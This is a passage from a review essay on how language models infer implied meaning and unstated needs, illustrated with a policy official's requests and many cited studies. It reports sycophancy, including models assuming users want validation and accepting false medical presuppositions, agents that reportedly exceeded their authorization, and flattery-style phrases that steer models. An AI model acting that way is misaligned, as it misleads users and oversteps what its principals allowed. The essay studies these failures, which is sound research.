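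It is less clear that the summary taught the models to infer better. According to the summary, when a remark seems to break a maxim, the speaker must mean something more than, or different from, its literal meaning. Sato and colleagues chose the five types of question that concern non-literal meaning, so a model that only became readier to reject literal readings would also have scored higher. Tests for missed constraints have the same problem when they include only cases where a constraint applies.

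The summary of Grice's theory may make smaller models worse at interpreting lies, possibly because the theory assumes that speakers cooperate. With the summary, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 77% to 66% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 82% to 72% on stories such as one in which a boy who has been watching television tells his mother that he has been reading. The larger models' scores did not show a similar drop.

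### Training on written-out reasoning

In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained models on both the right answers and explanations of implied meanings. Their dataset, ImpliedMeaningPreference, has about 66,000 entries, many of them indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote reasoning that leads to the correct interpretation, and a linguist wrote 50 templates for mistaken reasoning, such as treating the answer as irrelevant.

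Researchers trained three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, either to imitate good reasoning or to prefer it to bad reasoning. Training with reasoning improved scores by about 11 points on average over training on answers alone. More than half of that average comes from one comparison, in which training on answers alone had made Llama-3.2-1B worse. The best model, Gemma-2-2B, scored 93 with written-out reasoning and 82 without it, on a scale from 0 to 100 that accounts for both kinds of error. The 93 matched the score of Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model that had not received this training.

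Sravanthi and colleagues also tested Gemma on tasks outside its training. On figurative language, its score rose from 59 before this training to 62 after training with reasoning. Its average on three other tasks rose from 32 to 63, but this overstates how well the skill transferred. One of the three was Ruis's test, and they had already used its questions, with new answers, to make training data. On another, working out what a word refers to, the untrained model scored 16 and the version trained on answers alone scored 4. These low scores suggest that both versions had trouble with the task's format.

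In another check, mistaken reasoning replaced the correct reasoning in the training data, and scores fell as low as 2, so the content of the reasoning clearly mattered. But the model could have learned patterns specific to indirect yes-or-no answers rather than a general way to infer intentions.

A later test found little transfer. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapted this training to Qwen3-8B. The model's score on Ruis's test rose from 80% to 83%, but its score on Hu's items, which cover more kinds of implied meaning, fell from 73% to 70%. The adaptation kept the model's own reasoning and added the explanation afterwards, so it was not an exact repeat.

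### Comparing what was said with what might have been said

Park and colleagues' method, PragReST, teaches a model to consider what else a speaker could have said. For example, if the official had wanted only a list of countries for a letter, she would probably have asked for one. The Rational Speech Act framework expresses this comparison in numbers. The model produces its own training material in four steps.

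1. It writes short scenes with a question and answer about an implied meaning, then rejects the half it rates lowest. Qwen3-14B kept 3,000 of 6,000.
2. It answers the questions with instructions to compare the remark with alternatives, and keeps the responses whose final answers it judges correct.
3. It trains on those responses with the instructions removed, so that it learns to make the comparison unprompted.
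4. It practises on the questions again, and earns a reward when an untrained copy of the model judges its answer correct.

Qwen3-14B's average score on three tests rose from 78.7% to 84.2% after training. A control version, which went through the same steps but with general instructions about implied meaning, reached 81.7%. So a little over half of the gain came from practising on such questions, and the rest came from comparing alternatives. On Ruis's test, the advantage over the control was about as large as the variation between repeated training runs. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge changed little.

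On Hu's items, answers that missed the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, and overly literal ones fell from 30 to 15. But errors in which the model inferred something the scene didn't support did not fall. PragReST seems to teach some real inference, since scores rose on several kinds of test, but it doesn't teach the model when to stop inferring, even though the instructions in step 2 told it not to infer more than the context supported.

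None of these three projects used a paired test, which would put the same remark in one scene where it hints at something and another where it is meant literally. They also did not test the leading models of December 2026, which may have little to gain from becoming less literal. Gemini-3.5-Flash already gets nearly all of Hu's items right, though it may have been trained on them. For models that already recognise most hints, it is probably more important to fix the unsupported inferences that PragReST left in place.

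## How far should a model go beyond the words of a request?

A model can infer something correctly and still be wrong to act on it. For example, an adviser might rightly guess that the official is nervous about her budget review, but she may not want reassurance in a note on sugary drinks. How far a model should go depends partly on whether it is supposed to serve what she says, what she means, what she prefers, or what is good for her.

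### From instructions to interests

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates these aims and divides preferences into two kinds. Suppose the official now asks, "Write half a page showing that a tax on sugary drinks would work here." The adviser knows that the customs service can't collect a new tax until next year and that the official usually deletes caveats from drafts.

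| What the adviser follows | What that means | What the official gets |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What she tells the adviser to do | Half a page of arguments for the tax, strong or weak |
| Intention | What she means the adviser to do | The arguments most likely to persuade the people at the review |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | The same arguments without caveats |
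| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | The same arguments, plus a warning about the customs service |
| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Perhaps a balanced note instead, because a one-sided one could embarrass her |

Gabriel finds problems with all of these. Following instructions literally gives people what they asked for even when it harms them, as happened to King Midas when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Following intentions is better, but intentions can be based on mistakes, as the official's would be if she wrongly expected the tax to start this year.

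Revealed preferences are hard to infer because many aims can explain the same behaviour. The official may delete caveats because her minister dislikes them, or because she already knows them. People also choose things that harm them, and those who have learned to expect little may ask for little, as Taylor's library readers did. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to align a system with people's values.

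To follow informed preferences, the adviser has to guess what the official would think if she knew more. Judging her interests is harder. Most people agree that health and security are good for them, but the adviser can't tell from that whether a one-sided note is good for an official's career. Her interests may also conflict with other people's, since a note that wins her a promotion could leave the country with an unworkable tax. Gabriel therefore adds a sixth aim, values, meaning what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. He favours principles that let people direct a system within limits, but acknowledges that someone still has to choose those principles.

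For this request, informed preferences seem the best guide. The warning takes one sentence, and the official can delete it if she already knows.

### Sharing a problem without taking it over

Habgood-Coote describes advising as collaborative deliberation in which the problem and the responsibility for solving it remain the other person's. This suggests a limit on how far an adviser should go. In one of his examples, Tariq asks Hannah how to train for a marathon, and she writes him a plan. She then starts phoning him early in the morning, delivering meals and booking physiotherapy. All this may help, but she is no longer just advising him, and he could reasonably tell her to stop.

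In another example, Zahir complains about a colleague and gets annoyed when Marta suggests ways to manage the relationship. He only wanted to vent, and Marta read too much into his complaint by treating it as a request for a solution.

Habgood-Coote allows advisers to argue with the people they advise, even about what those people want, although an adviser's role may limit this. For example, a financial adviser who urged a client to care more about their family would overstep. On this view, an adviser can tell the official that a one-sided note is a bad idea, but writing a balanced note and presenting it as the one she asked for would take the decision away from her.

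The main objection to serving people's interests is that a model acting on its own judgement of what is good for users limits their autonomy, and they can't correct that judgement if the model doesn't reveal it. One way to avoid this is to advise only by asking questions. For example, when Fred is considering moving away from his partner, his friend Alex asks how they might handle the distance and what his partner thinks, but recommends nothing. Habgood-Coote argues that this respects Fred's autonomy and helps him learn to make such decisions. But he notes that some people lack facts, and others are so far out of their depth that they need a plain recommendation. The official mostly lacks facts, which questions about her views on taxation would not supply.

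Answering only the literal request can also limit a person's autonomy. The official has less control over what happens at the review if the adviser leaves out the customs problem because she didn't ask about it.

Following an instruction literally can also fail the person who wrote it. *System prompts vs partner adaptation in LLMs*, the forum study mentioned earlier, describes a model told to be "a warm and friendly helper for young children". In its written reasoning, the model identified the user as an adult with real-world concerns, but it still decided to use very simple words and short sentences. The post calls this sensible, because developers train models to follow instructions. But whoever wrote the instruction probably expected children to use the assistant and didn't want it to talk to adults that way.

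The objection from autonomy therefore applies much more strongly to replacing what someone asked for than to adding to it. A long or irrelevant addition can be a nuisance, but the user can see it and ignore it.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave and which it uses in training them. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that helpfulness does not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". They want Claude to care about people's "deep interests and intentions" while treating them as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. This approach combines several of Gabriel's aims.

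The constitution distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals and tells Claude to interpret the immediate desires neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument changed. A programmer who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. When a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask.

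In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Askell says that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic". She adds that telling someone something hard to hear can be a way of caring for them.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, published in May 2024 and revised several times since. In the first version, OpenAI told models to follow explicit instructions and reasonably address implied intent without overstepping. Models were to ask instead of guessing when a live user's request was very unclear, but by default not to ask when no user was there to reply. Both companies therefore tell models not to take requests too literally or go too far beyond them. OpenAI was more specific in 2024 about when to ask, while Anthropic relies more on judgement. Askell and Carlsmith argue that rules can fail when a model follows them rigidly. Their example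 is a rule to always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even if that isn't in the person's interest.

Such documents show what developers want, but models may behave differently. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had authorized.

### Keeping track of the context

A model can't tell what is too literal or too liberal unless it keeps track of who is asking and why. Sterken and Kirkpatrick, in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context* (2025), propose 11 standards for this, which they call CONTEXT-ALIGN. Several bear directly on advice:

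- The model should update the common ground as a conversation develops, and keep the common ground of different conversations separate.
- It should work out or ask which audience the user has in mind.
- It should point out misunderstandings and ask the user to resolve ambiguities.
- Users should be able to ask what the model takes the context to be, and correct it.
- The model should remember relevant facts from earlier conversations, within the limits of privacy.

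The fourth would be particularly useful to the official. If she could see that the model is writing for the public, she could tell it that the note is for her minister.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick argue that current designs may prevent models from fully meeting these standards. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the model loses the earliest parts, which may include the user's explanation of what she wants. Developers can summarise the earlier text, enlarge the window, or store information and retrieve it later. But summaries lose detail, and a larger window costs more to run and doesn't help the model tell which parts matter.

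Keeping more text can also lead the model to mix up matters that the user considers separate, because it receives everything as one long string. In a technical support chat, for example, it might confuse a question about a software bug with a later one about a bill. Sterken and Kirkpatrick call this context collapse, a term from research on social media, where friends, relatives and employers may all read the same post.

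These risks are real, but they don't show the limit is fundamental. A long string can label who said what and when, and GPT-5.1 could tell the two speakers apart in the block-building game. Sterken and Kirkpatrick also illustrate their argument with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are several generations old.

MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that features meant to tailor a model to its user can increase sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. If a model remembers that the official deletes caveats, it might stop writing them. But Jain, one of the researchers, thinks developers can personalise models without making them overly agreeable.

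### Assuming that people want reassurance

Sycophancy can come from misreading what someone wants. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as excessively protecting a user's desired self-image. A model might do this by telling someone who has behaved badly that they did nothing wrong.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, suggest that models do this because they overestimate how often people want reassurance. They gave models requests for personal advice and asked for three guesses about each user's state of mind. Some requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the researchers chose posts by people who were. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the guesses. For the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's responses and 27%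 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For ordinary chatbot conversations, the guesses were mostly about creative writing.

These counts don't show that the guesses were wrong, since someone who asks strangers to judge a quarrel may well hope to hear that they were right. A survey provides better evidence, because people expected objective information significantly more often when they imagined asking an AI system a question than when they imagined asking a person the same question. Models learn largely from conversations between people, so they may have learned to expect people to want comfort more often than their own users do.

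Cheng and colleagues also trained probes to find the internal activity associated with each assumption, and then adjusted that activity. This changed how sycophantic the answers were, which suggests that the assumptions help to cause the behaviour. Most of the adjustments had the predicted effect. The exception was adjusting the assumption that the user wants objectivity, which had the opposite effect, so the probes may not measure exactly what their names suggest.

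Correctly guessing that someone wants reassurance doesn't settle what a model should say. If the official asks whether her draft is ready and hopes to hear "yes" when it isn't, that answer would please her but could lead her to present a bad draft to the minister. The model can politely tell her what is wrong with it.

### Accepting what a question takes for granted

A model can also trust a questioner too much. People often accept each other's presuppositions without comment to keep a conversation going, which linguists call accommodation. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky use this idea in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (2026) to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. They found that models treat the user as a reliable source by default, and that prompting models to trust the user less reduces sycophancy.

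Answering only the literal question can be dangerous in medicine. For *Cancer-Myth*, three cancer physicians assessed models' answers to real patients' questions and found them generally accurate, but the models often failed to correct false presuppositions. In one question from the resulting test, someone whose husband has early-stage rectal cancer asks how soon after his colostomy they can travel. The false belief is presumably that he needs a colostomy, which many patients at that stage do not. Gemini 2.5 Pro overlooked this and assessed the travel plans. It gave the highest possible score to the assumption that the user was right, explaining that planning a trip after the operation was completely reasonable.

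*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) explains why correcting a presupposition is harder than recognising a good correction. If someone asks how old the current king of France is, anyone can see that "There is no king of France" is a suitable reply. But to produce that reply, a speaker has to notice the false presupposition, decide to challenge it instead of answering the question, and word the correction.

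A correction alone may not be enough. Sambara, Pu and colleagues say in *MedRedFlag* that safe medical communication usually corrects the misconception and then responds to the patient's underlying situation. Such a reply departs from the wording of the question to address the practical concern behind it. The couple still want to know what treatment will mean for their plans, even once the colostomy is no longer part of the question.

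### "This is urgent"

Words that leave a task unchanged can still affect what a model does. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) tested 400 short phrases on five open-weight models, including Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B. Each prompt contained two contradictory instructions, such as to argue that remote work improves productivity and to argue that remote work reduces it. With no added phrase, the models tried to follow both instructions in 75–97% of cases.

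The researchers then placed a phrase before the second instruction. The models followed only that instruction in 27–64% of cases, depending on the model. Nonsense text in the same place also had some effect, but the rate was 43–233% higher with meaningful phrases. The most effective kinds were reminders of past favours ("I've been patient and understanding with you"), claims of authority and direct commands. The ten strongest phrases worked 74–85% of the time, while the ten weakest, which mentioned what other people do or posed hypotheticals, worked less than 11% of the time. The kinds that worked best were largely the same across models.

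Some of this is good pragmatic inference. If a message contains two incompatible instructions and the user introduces one with "Make this the sole focus right now", the model should follow that one. Geng and colleagues agree that such sensitivity isn't necessarily a flaw. The reminders of past favours are more worrying, because a user's patience with a model is no reason to rank one instruction above another. Yet these reminders also draw attention to one instruction, and a reasonable listener might take that as a sign of what the user cares about most.

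When giving advice, an adviser should distinguish evidence about the request from evidence about the world. "This is urgent" is a good reason to send the official a shorter note sooner, but not to be more confident that the tax would work. The experiment measured only which instruction models followed, so it doesn't show whether such phrases also distort their factual judgements.

### Kindness and information

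A cook who asks a friend about a bad cake may want an honest opinion, some encouragement or both. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, used an extension of the Rational Speech Act framework to measure how models balance these aims. In its simpler form, a speaker who would give the cake s stars scores each possible remark u as follows:

score(u) = φ · log L₀(s | u) + (1 − φ) · E[stars | u]

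L₀(s | u) is the probability that a literal listener assigns to the true rating, and E[stars | u] is the average rating that listener would infer. The weight φ runs from 0 (only kindness matters) to 1 (only information matters).

Suppose the cake deserves one star. "Not amazing" rules out five stars and leaves the other four ratings equally likely, so the true rating has a probability of 0.25 and the average is 2.5. Suppose "terrible" gives one star a probability of 0.8 and two stars 0.2, for an average of 1.2. The speaker should then say "terrible" if φ is above about 0.53, and "not amazing" if it is lower. (The probabilities are invented.)

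The full model adds a speaker who also cares about seeming honest or kind, and φ is then the balance this speaker wants to project. In an earlier experiment, φ was 0.49 for people trying to be informative, 0.37 for people trying to be kind and 0.36 for people trying to be both. People with both aims tended to choose indirect remarks like "not amazing" for bad work.

Murthy and colleagues gave similar scenes to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Models that reasoned before answering projected more concern for information, with φ about 0.2 higher than in models that didn't. But the researchers mostly compared different models, such as ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini, so something other than reasoning may explain the difference.

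They also followed two smaller open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, through preference training, and the balance shifted most in the first quarter of training. The models gave more weight to kindness after training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data than after training on a more varied set of instructions, but the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of dataset.

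Murthy and colleagues found no strong sign of sycophancy, which they would expect to appear as a wish to seem kind with little concern for actually being kind or informative. This is consistent with the finding that models often assume people want validation, because the cake scenes gave the model the true rating and a list of eight remarks, so it never had to form its own opinion of someone's work or write a reply. The scenes also didn't say whether the cook wanted honesty, which a good adviser would try to find out first.

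### When speakers don't cooperate

In Grice's account, listeners presume that a speaker is cooperating, but they can't presume this of a witness under cross-examination. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) gives the example of a flight attendant who is asked whether she ever falsified a safety report. She replies that, to her knowledge, a colleague once corrected one. This suggests that she never falsified any herself, but she hasn't said so. A trusting listener will think she has denied the charge, while a more careful one will notice that the answer helps her now and lets her deny later that she meant to suggest it.

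GPT-4o made a different mistake. It correctly identified the reply as evasive but concluded that this harmed her case. Zheng and colleagues argue that the model judged the reply by the maxim she broke and ignored what she gained by breaking it.

They tested this more widely on cross-examinations from three American trials, including O.J. Simpson's. Three annotators labelled whether each of about 800 answers broke one of Grice's maxims and whether it helped or hurt the witness's side. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, models averaged 0.80 for spotting irrelevant answers and 0.93 for untruthful ones. These scores overstate the models' ability, because most answers broke no maxim. Models averaged 0.14 for judging whom an answer helped, compared with 0.59 among the annotators.

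Larger models did better, but versions that reasoned first were often worse at recognising when an answer hurt the witness. In one case, an expert witness admitted that a court had once rejected testimony based on his work. A model first classed this answer as harmful, then changed its answer to beneficial because he had played down the rejection. The annotators were not lawyers. The models included GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind those of December 2026.

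Someone asking for advice usually has every reason to cooperate, so a model would be wrong to suspect her of trying to mislead it. Models make a similar mistake in DRInQ when they read hostile motives into innocent questions. But she may pass on statements from people with other aims. Suppose the official pastes in a letter from a drinks manufacturer saying that "several countries have reconsidered their taxes". This implies that those countries abolished the taxes, but it would be literally true if they had looked at them again and kept them. A model should read her own message cooperatively and check what the letter implies before repeating it to her.

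## How well do models infer what policymakers need?

Officials often have to answer other people's questions. Suppose the official's minister is now interested in more than taxes, and the minister's office sends her a one-line request: "What could we do to get people to drink less sugar?" She pastes it into a language model, which has plenty of information about sugar policy but none about the minister.

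### What the commission leaves out

A colleague would want to know five things before answering: how much money there is, when parliament could pass a law, what the minister has the power to do, what the government has already tried, and what would be politically acceptable. Any one of them can change the right answer. (The details below are invented.)

| What the commission leaves out | Suppose that | The adviser should then | Where an adviser could find out |
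|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The department has none to spare this year | Drop the publicity campaign and lead with something cheap, such as limits on advertising | Internal spending plans |
| Calendar | Parliament has no time for a new law before the election | Lead with rules the minister can change without one, such as what schools may sell | Mostly public sources |
| Authority | The minister runs health, not finance | Present a tax as something to persuade the finance minister to adopt | Public sources, once the adviser knows who is asking |
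| Past attempts | Manufacturers broke a voluntary agreement three years ago | Leave out another agreement, or explain why it would work this time | Published evaluations, old files or colleagues' memories |
| Acceptability | The minister has privately promised a colleague not to support new taxes | Put other options first | Only people close to the minister |

The last column matters when judging a model. No adviser could infer the private promise from the commission, so a model that suggests a tax hasn't inferred anything wrongly, although it could have asked or stated its assumption. But if the official mentions the promise and the model still suggests a tax first, it has failed to use what she told it.

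In research by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, policymakers wanted quick answers about what the government had tried before, who tried it and why it worked or failed. Much of this information sits in separate departments or in people's heads, where a model can't reach it. Other departments can also spot problems that a policy's drafters miss. When British ministers planned to extend the charge for plastic bags in 2018–19, the proposal at first left out small retailers. The government corrected this after circulating the plan to the Cabinet for comment.

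One idea from a Nesta workshop is to build profiles of ministers' preferences, which a model could use to give proposals a first review. These profiles might give the model some of what officials now learn by watching a minister at work. But a profile based on past decisions would have the weakness Gabriel saw in revealed preferences, since a minister who rejected a tax last year may have objected only to its timing.

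### Recommendations from a ready-made case

Making recommendations is much easier when someone else has already found the problem and the evidence. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) introduces PubRec-Bench, which tests models in this easier situation. It uses 110 British and American reports about care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children. Two people read each report and picked out passages of evidence and the report's recommendations based on them. Models then received the evidence and wrote their own recommendations.

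Experts with government policymaking experience rated 240 recommendations by GPT-4o. When the prompt contained no worked example, the recommendations averaged about 2.8 out of 3 for relevance to the evidence. The experts judged about 60% of the recommendations actionable, meaning an agency could put them into practice as part of a policy.

These are good scores, but the task leaves out much of what makes advising difficult. The reports averaged between 8,000 and 13,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), while the evidence passages averaged between 200 and 750. The people preparing the data had already decided what mattered and kept a passage only if it clearly led to a recommendation. A minister's question comes with no such passage, so the adviser has to work out which problem the minister has in mind, find evidence about it and choose a remedy the minister can use.

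Even a well-chosen passage can leave out who could carry out a recommendation. In one example, the passage describes social workers who should have looked more closely at a family's relationships. The human reviewers recommended that a body called SHIELD produce a "7 minute briefing" for practitioners. The published passage doesn't mention SHIELD, so the reviewers presumably knew from elsewhere that it could do this. A model with only the passage could recommend better guidance but couldn't say who should write it.

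Edwards and colleagues didn't ask the experts to rate whether a recommendation was feasible for a particular institution or suited the political context, though they suggest this for future work. The experts also didn't judge whether the human recommendations were actionable, so it is unclear whether 60% is low. Agreement among the raters was fairly low, and the paper reports five raters in one place and two in another.

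Tests of policy knowledge have a similar limit. *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on roughly 21,000 questions about Chinese and American policy. The questions measure whether a model can recall, understand and apply a policy, but not whether it can tell what someone needs to know about it.

### Ambitious plans for Chinese social security

Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, compared models with human researchers. They took ten papers from a 2024 volume of *Chinese Social Security Review*, removed the policy recommendations, and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write new ones from the remaining text. Three experts then ranked the three sets of recommendations for each paper without knowing who or what had written them.

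DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o came last on nine. The human authors came first only once, on a paper about families caring for disabled elderly people.

The experts liked DeepSeek-R1's specific measures, numerical targets and attention to how departments would work together, but they found its proposals more expensive, riskier and harder to implement than the human ones. For a paper on social insurance for delivery riders, it proposed that platforms deduct contributions automatically, that firms evading contributions pay fines of two to three times what they owed, and that blockchain records of working hours help decide who qualifies. Unlike the human authors, it included a feasibility assessment, which stated that the costs were controllable and that there would be little resistance. Including such an assessment therefore doesn't show that a model has examined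 the obstacles carefully.

GPT-4o's advice had the opposite problem, vagueness, but it also overlooked obstacles. The model recommended hiring more professional carers, although China is about three million short. It also recommended wider subsidies without saying who would pay for them. An adviser could have considered the shortage and the funding without knowing anything private about the person asking.

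Ke and colleagues think the models ignore obstacles to their policies because they have no experience of the real world. That may be right, but the wording of the prompt is a simpler explanation. The models were asked for a comprehensive analysis and actionable recommendations, and weren't told the reader, budget or deadline. A long and ambitious list is a reasonable response to that request. To find out which explanation is better, the researchers would need to repeat the task with a prompt that includes a constraint, such as the ministry having no new money.

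The rankings need some caution because the study was small, with only ten papers and three experts. The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 condense the authors' paragraphs into bullet points to disguise which recommendations were human. Other people checked that the meaning had survived, but some of the authors' reasoning may have been lost. Ke and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o because of its Chinese training data, but the difference could equally well arise because DeepSeek-R1 reasons before answering and GPT-4o does not. Both models are now several generations old.

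### Guessing why a politician wants something

Showing a model a proposal and asking for the reasons behind it is a test closer to the official's problem. Lucau and Voicu (2026) did this in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* with 15 Romanian law proposals, each with an official statement of reasons. Six models wrote their own version of the reasons five times per proposal, and another model scored how closely each version matched the official statement on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-chat and GPT-5-mini all averaged about 4.6, while the three Llama models averaged between 3.8 and 4.0.

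The models did best on proposals that implemented European Union directives or changed procedures, averaging 4.5. They did worse on proposals that came out of domestic politics, averaging 3.9 on one that set aside money for a particular religious institution. Lucau and Voicu argue that the models can reproduce reasons that follow a familiar template but make up plausible ones when the real reasons depend on local circumstances. Similarly, a model can easily guess that a minister who asks about sugar is concerned about health, but is much less likely to guess that a coalition partner has demanded a sugar policy by the spring.

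Claude Haiku 4.5 usually identified the right kinds of argument but was less accurate on facts, making errors such as inventing article numbers. A busy official might miss these errors because the rest of the text reads like a real memorandum.

The scores are probably too generous. The judging model never gave less than 3, and it tended to score longer answers higher. The three best models wrote 5,500 to 8,600 characters on average, compared with about 3,000 for the Llama models. The scores also measure how well a model matches an official statement, which gives the reasons a politician is willing to publish. A model could match that statement perfectly without identifying what the politician actually wanted.

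### Questioning the question

Sometimes the most helpful response to a request for advice is to ask whether the person is making the decision in the right way. In Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a researcher at an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI imagined four people asking for help:

- the head of an AI company, who is deciding whether to pause development after worrying but inconclusive safety tests;
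- an aide to a US senator, who has to recommend which health bills to prioritise;
- an OpenAI executive, who is about to divide computing power among competing teams;
- a product manager, who wants a change of career.

The researcher wrote an ideal response to each and compared it with responses from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The main complaint was that the models often analysed the question posed in detail when they could have recognised that they lacked the context to do it well. They seldom asked whether the person had to decide now, alone, or between only two options.

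This complaint rests mostly on the two cases about AI companies. In the ideal response to the executive, the assistant asks whether the meeting could take a different form or will go ahead regardless. The executive replies that it was arranged a while ago and that there is no time for a longer process. The assistant accepts this and recommends how to divide the computing power. The assistant learns from one question that the executive's time and authority are limited, but the researcher also invented the executive's reply.

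The aide's request is the only one about public policy, and it leaves much less to infer. The aide has a briefing on about a dozen bills and must pick two or three. According to the prompt, the senator wants to get bills passed and take positions that are popular in her state, and her seat isn't very safe. The researcher wanted the models to advise on that basis but also to point out that a bill on pandemic preparedness could do a great deal of good, even though it wouldn't win many votes. A couple of models mentioned this, but only briefly.

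That is mainly a disagreement about values, not a failure to infer what the senator wants. The note includes draft rules for developers that are meant to limit such additions. Under these rules, a model should say openly that it is raising a separate point, make more effort to raise it when the stakes are high, and hold back if the user would find it preachy. Before questioning how someone has framed a decision, it should consider whether they would thank it, now or in hindsight. If the user has asked a clear question and given enough context, the model should simply answer.

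These rules seem sensible for the aide. They would also stop a model from lecturing the official about how she makes decisions when she has half a page due at four o'clock.

The researcher spent a couple of days on the exercise and calls its conclusions very tentative. One person wrote the requests and the ideal responses and judged the models against them, so the note records that person's judgement and doesn't measure how often models make these mistakes.

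### What officials say

Officials who use models describe both benefits and risks. *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (Hart, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 37 senior public servants from 22 Australian government bodies, held between November 2024 and January 2025. Some used Microsoft's Copilot to write first drafts of policy briefs. Others used it or ChatGPT to get an initial idea of an issue's risks and possible solutions. A few uses would help fill in what a request for a brief leaves out, such as searching for the past views of ministers and parties, or building an assistant from an agency's own laws, policies and procedures.

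The interviewees worried that these tools produce an answer even when they lack the necessary data. One described the risk that officials will defer to a model because "maybe it knows something that I don't". But officials know more than the model about most of the facts missing from a commission.

Some officials also used tools their agencies had not approved, because the approved ones were less capable. One paid for a ChatGPT subscription and used it on a personal iPad. An official who does this presumably shouldn't upload confidential papers, so the more capable model may have less information about what the minister needs.

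Hart and colleagues recruited people, partly through professional networks, who already knew something about these tools, and interviewed them for an average of 33 minutes. They recorded what officials thought of the tools before today's models existed, but didn't check whether a model's draft was what a minister had wanted.

### Do models use the cues they have?

To tell whether a model lacked information or ignored it, researchers can supply the information and see whether the answer changes.

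*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) had four models divide a national social budget among 12 areas, six times each for Spain and Germany. The prompt described each country's problems, including high youth unemployment in Spain and the integration of more than two million refugees in Germany. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 proposed much the same budget for both countries. Grok-4 gave migration 3.4% in Spain and 4.8% in Germany. Claude Sonnet 4's budgets differed most between the countries, with pensions receiving 25.6% in Spain and 19.7% in Germany, and health receiving a larger share in Germany than in Spain.

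A bigger change isn't obviously better, since both prompts mentioned an ageing population and the two governments spend their money in broadly similar ways. The models' pension allocations are more revealing. European governments spend roughly 40–45% of their social budgets on pensions and older people, largely because of commitments built up over decades. The models gave pensions about 15% on average, and GPT-4o gave them only 8%. Part of the gap arises because the models also had to fund education, which the European figures exclude. The models may also have assumed they were designing a budget from scratch. But a finance minister who asked for a usable budget would expect an adviser to account for pensions already being paid.

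Newer models clearly respond to one kind of cue, the user's own opinion. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), Pradhan, Fore and colleagues tested six models on 50 disputed policy questions, such as whether a universal basic income should replace means-tested welfare. They first made each model choose a side, then asked it for help with the same question twice, once with the user leaning towards each side. Two other models scored every reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the tested model had chosen.

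Let a be the score when the user leans towards the model's side, and b the score when the user leans the other way. The influence of the model's own position, m, and that of the user's, d, are then:

m = (a + b) ÷ 2

d = (a − b) ÷ 2

A model that always backs the user fully has a = 4 and b = −4, so m = 0 and d = 4. A model that always backs its own side has a = b = 4, so m = 4 and d = 0. If a model never favours either side, m and d are both 0.

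GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user. Grok 4.6 gave more weight to its own position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. All six argued convincingly for either side when told to, so a lack of ability doesn't explain these differences.

An adviser can use a stated opinion, just as it can use "This is urgent", to understand the request, but not to judge whether a policy works. If the official writes that her minister leans against new taxes, the adviser should develop other options first. Putting advertising limits first because of the minister's view could count as following the user, but so could wrongly saying that taxes don't work. A high d may therefore reflect good judgement, sycophancy or both.

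The official would also want to know when a model is pushing its own view. Pradhan and colleagues tested this on policy and four other subjects, including etiquette and software, with prompts in which the user discussed a question but didn't have to make the decision. Of the replies that criticised only the user's side, 15% disclosed that the model had a view of its own. The rate was 42% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 1% for Grok 4.6. These figures depend on labels from other models, and the researchers used only one template for each type of request. The models tested are fairly recent but don't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

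Both of these studies vary a fact that they state explicitly. It is hard to find a study that keeps a policymaker's question fixed and changes only a constraint that the question leaves unstated, although one may exist. The paired tests used for the car-wash question suggest a design for such a study. The official could forward the minister's commission with a long email thread attached, and the researchers would change one sentence in the thread.

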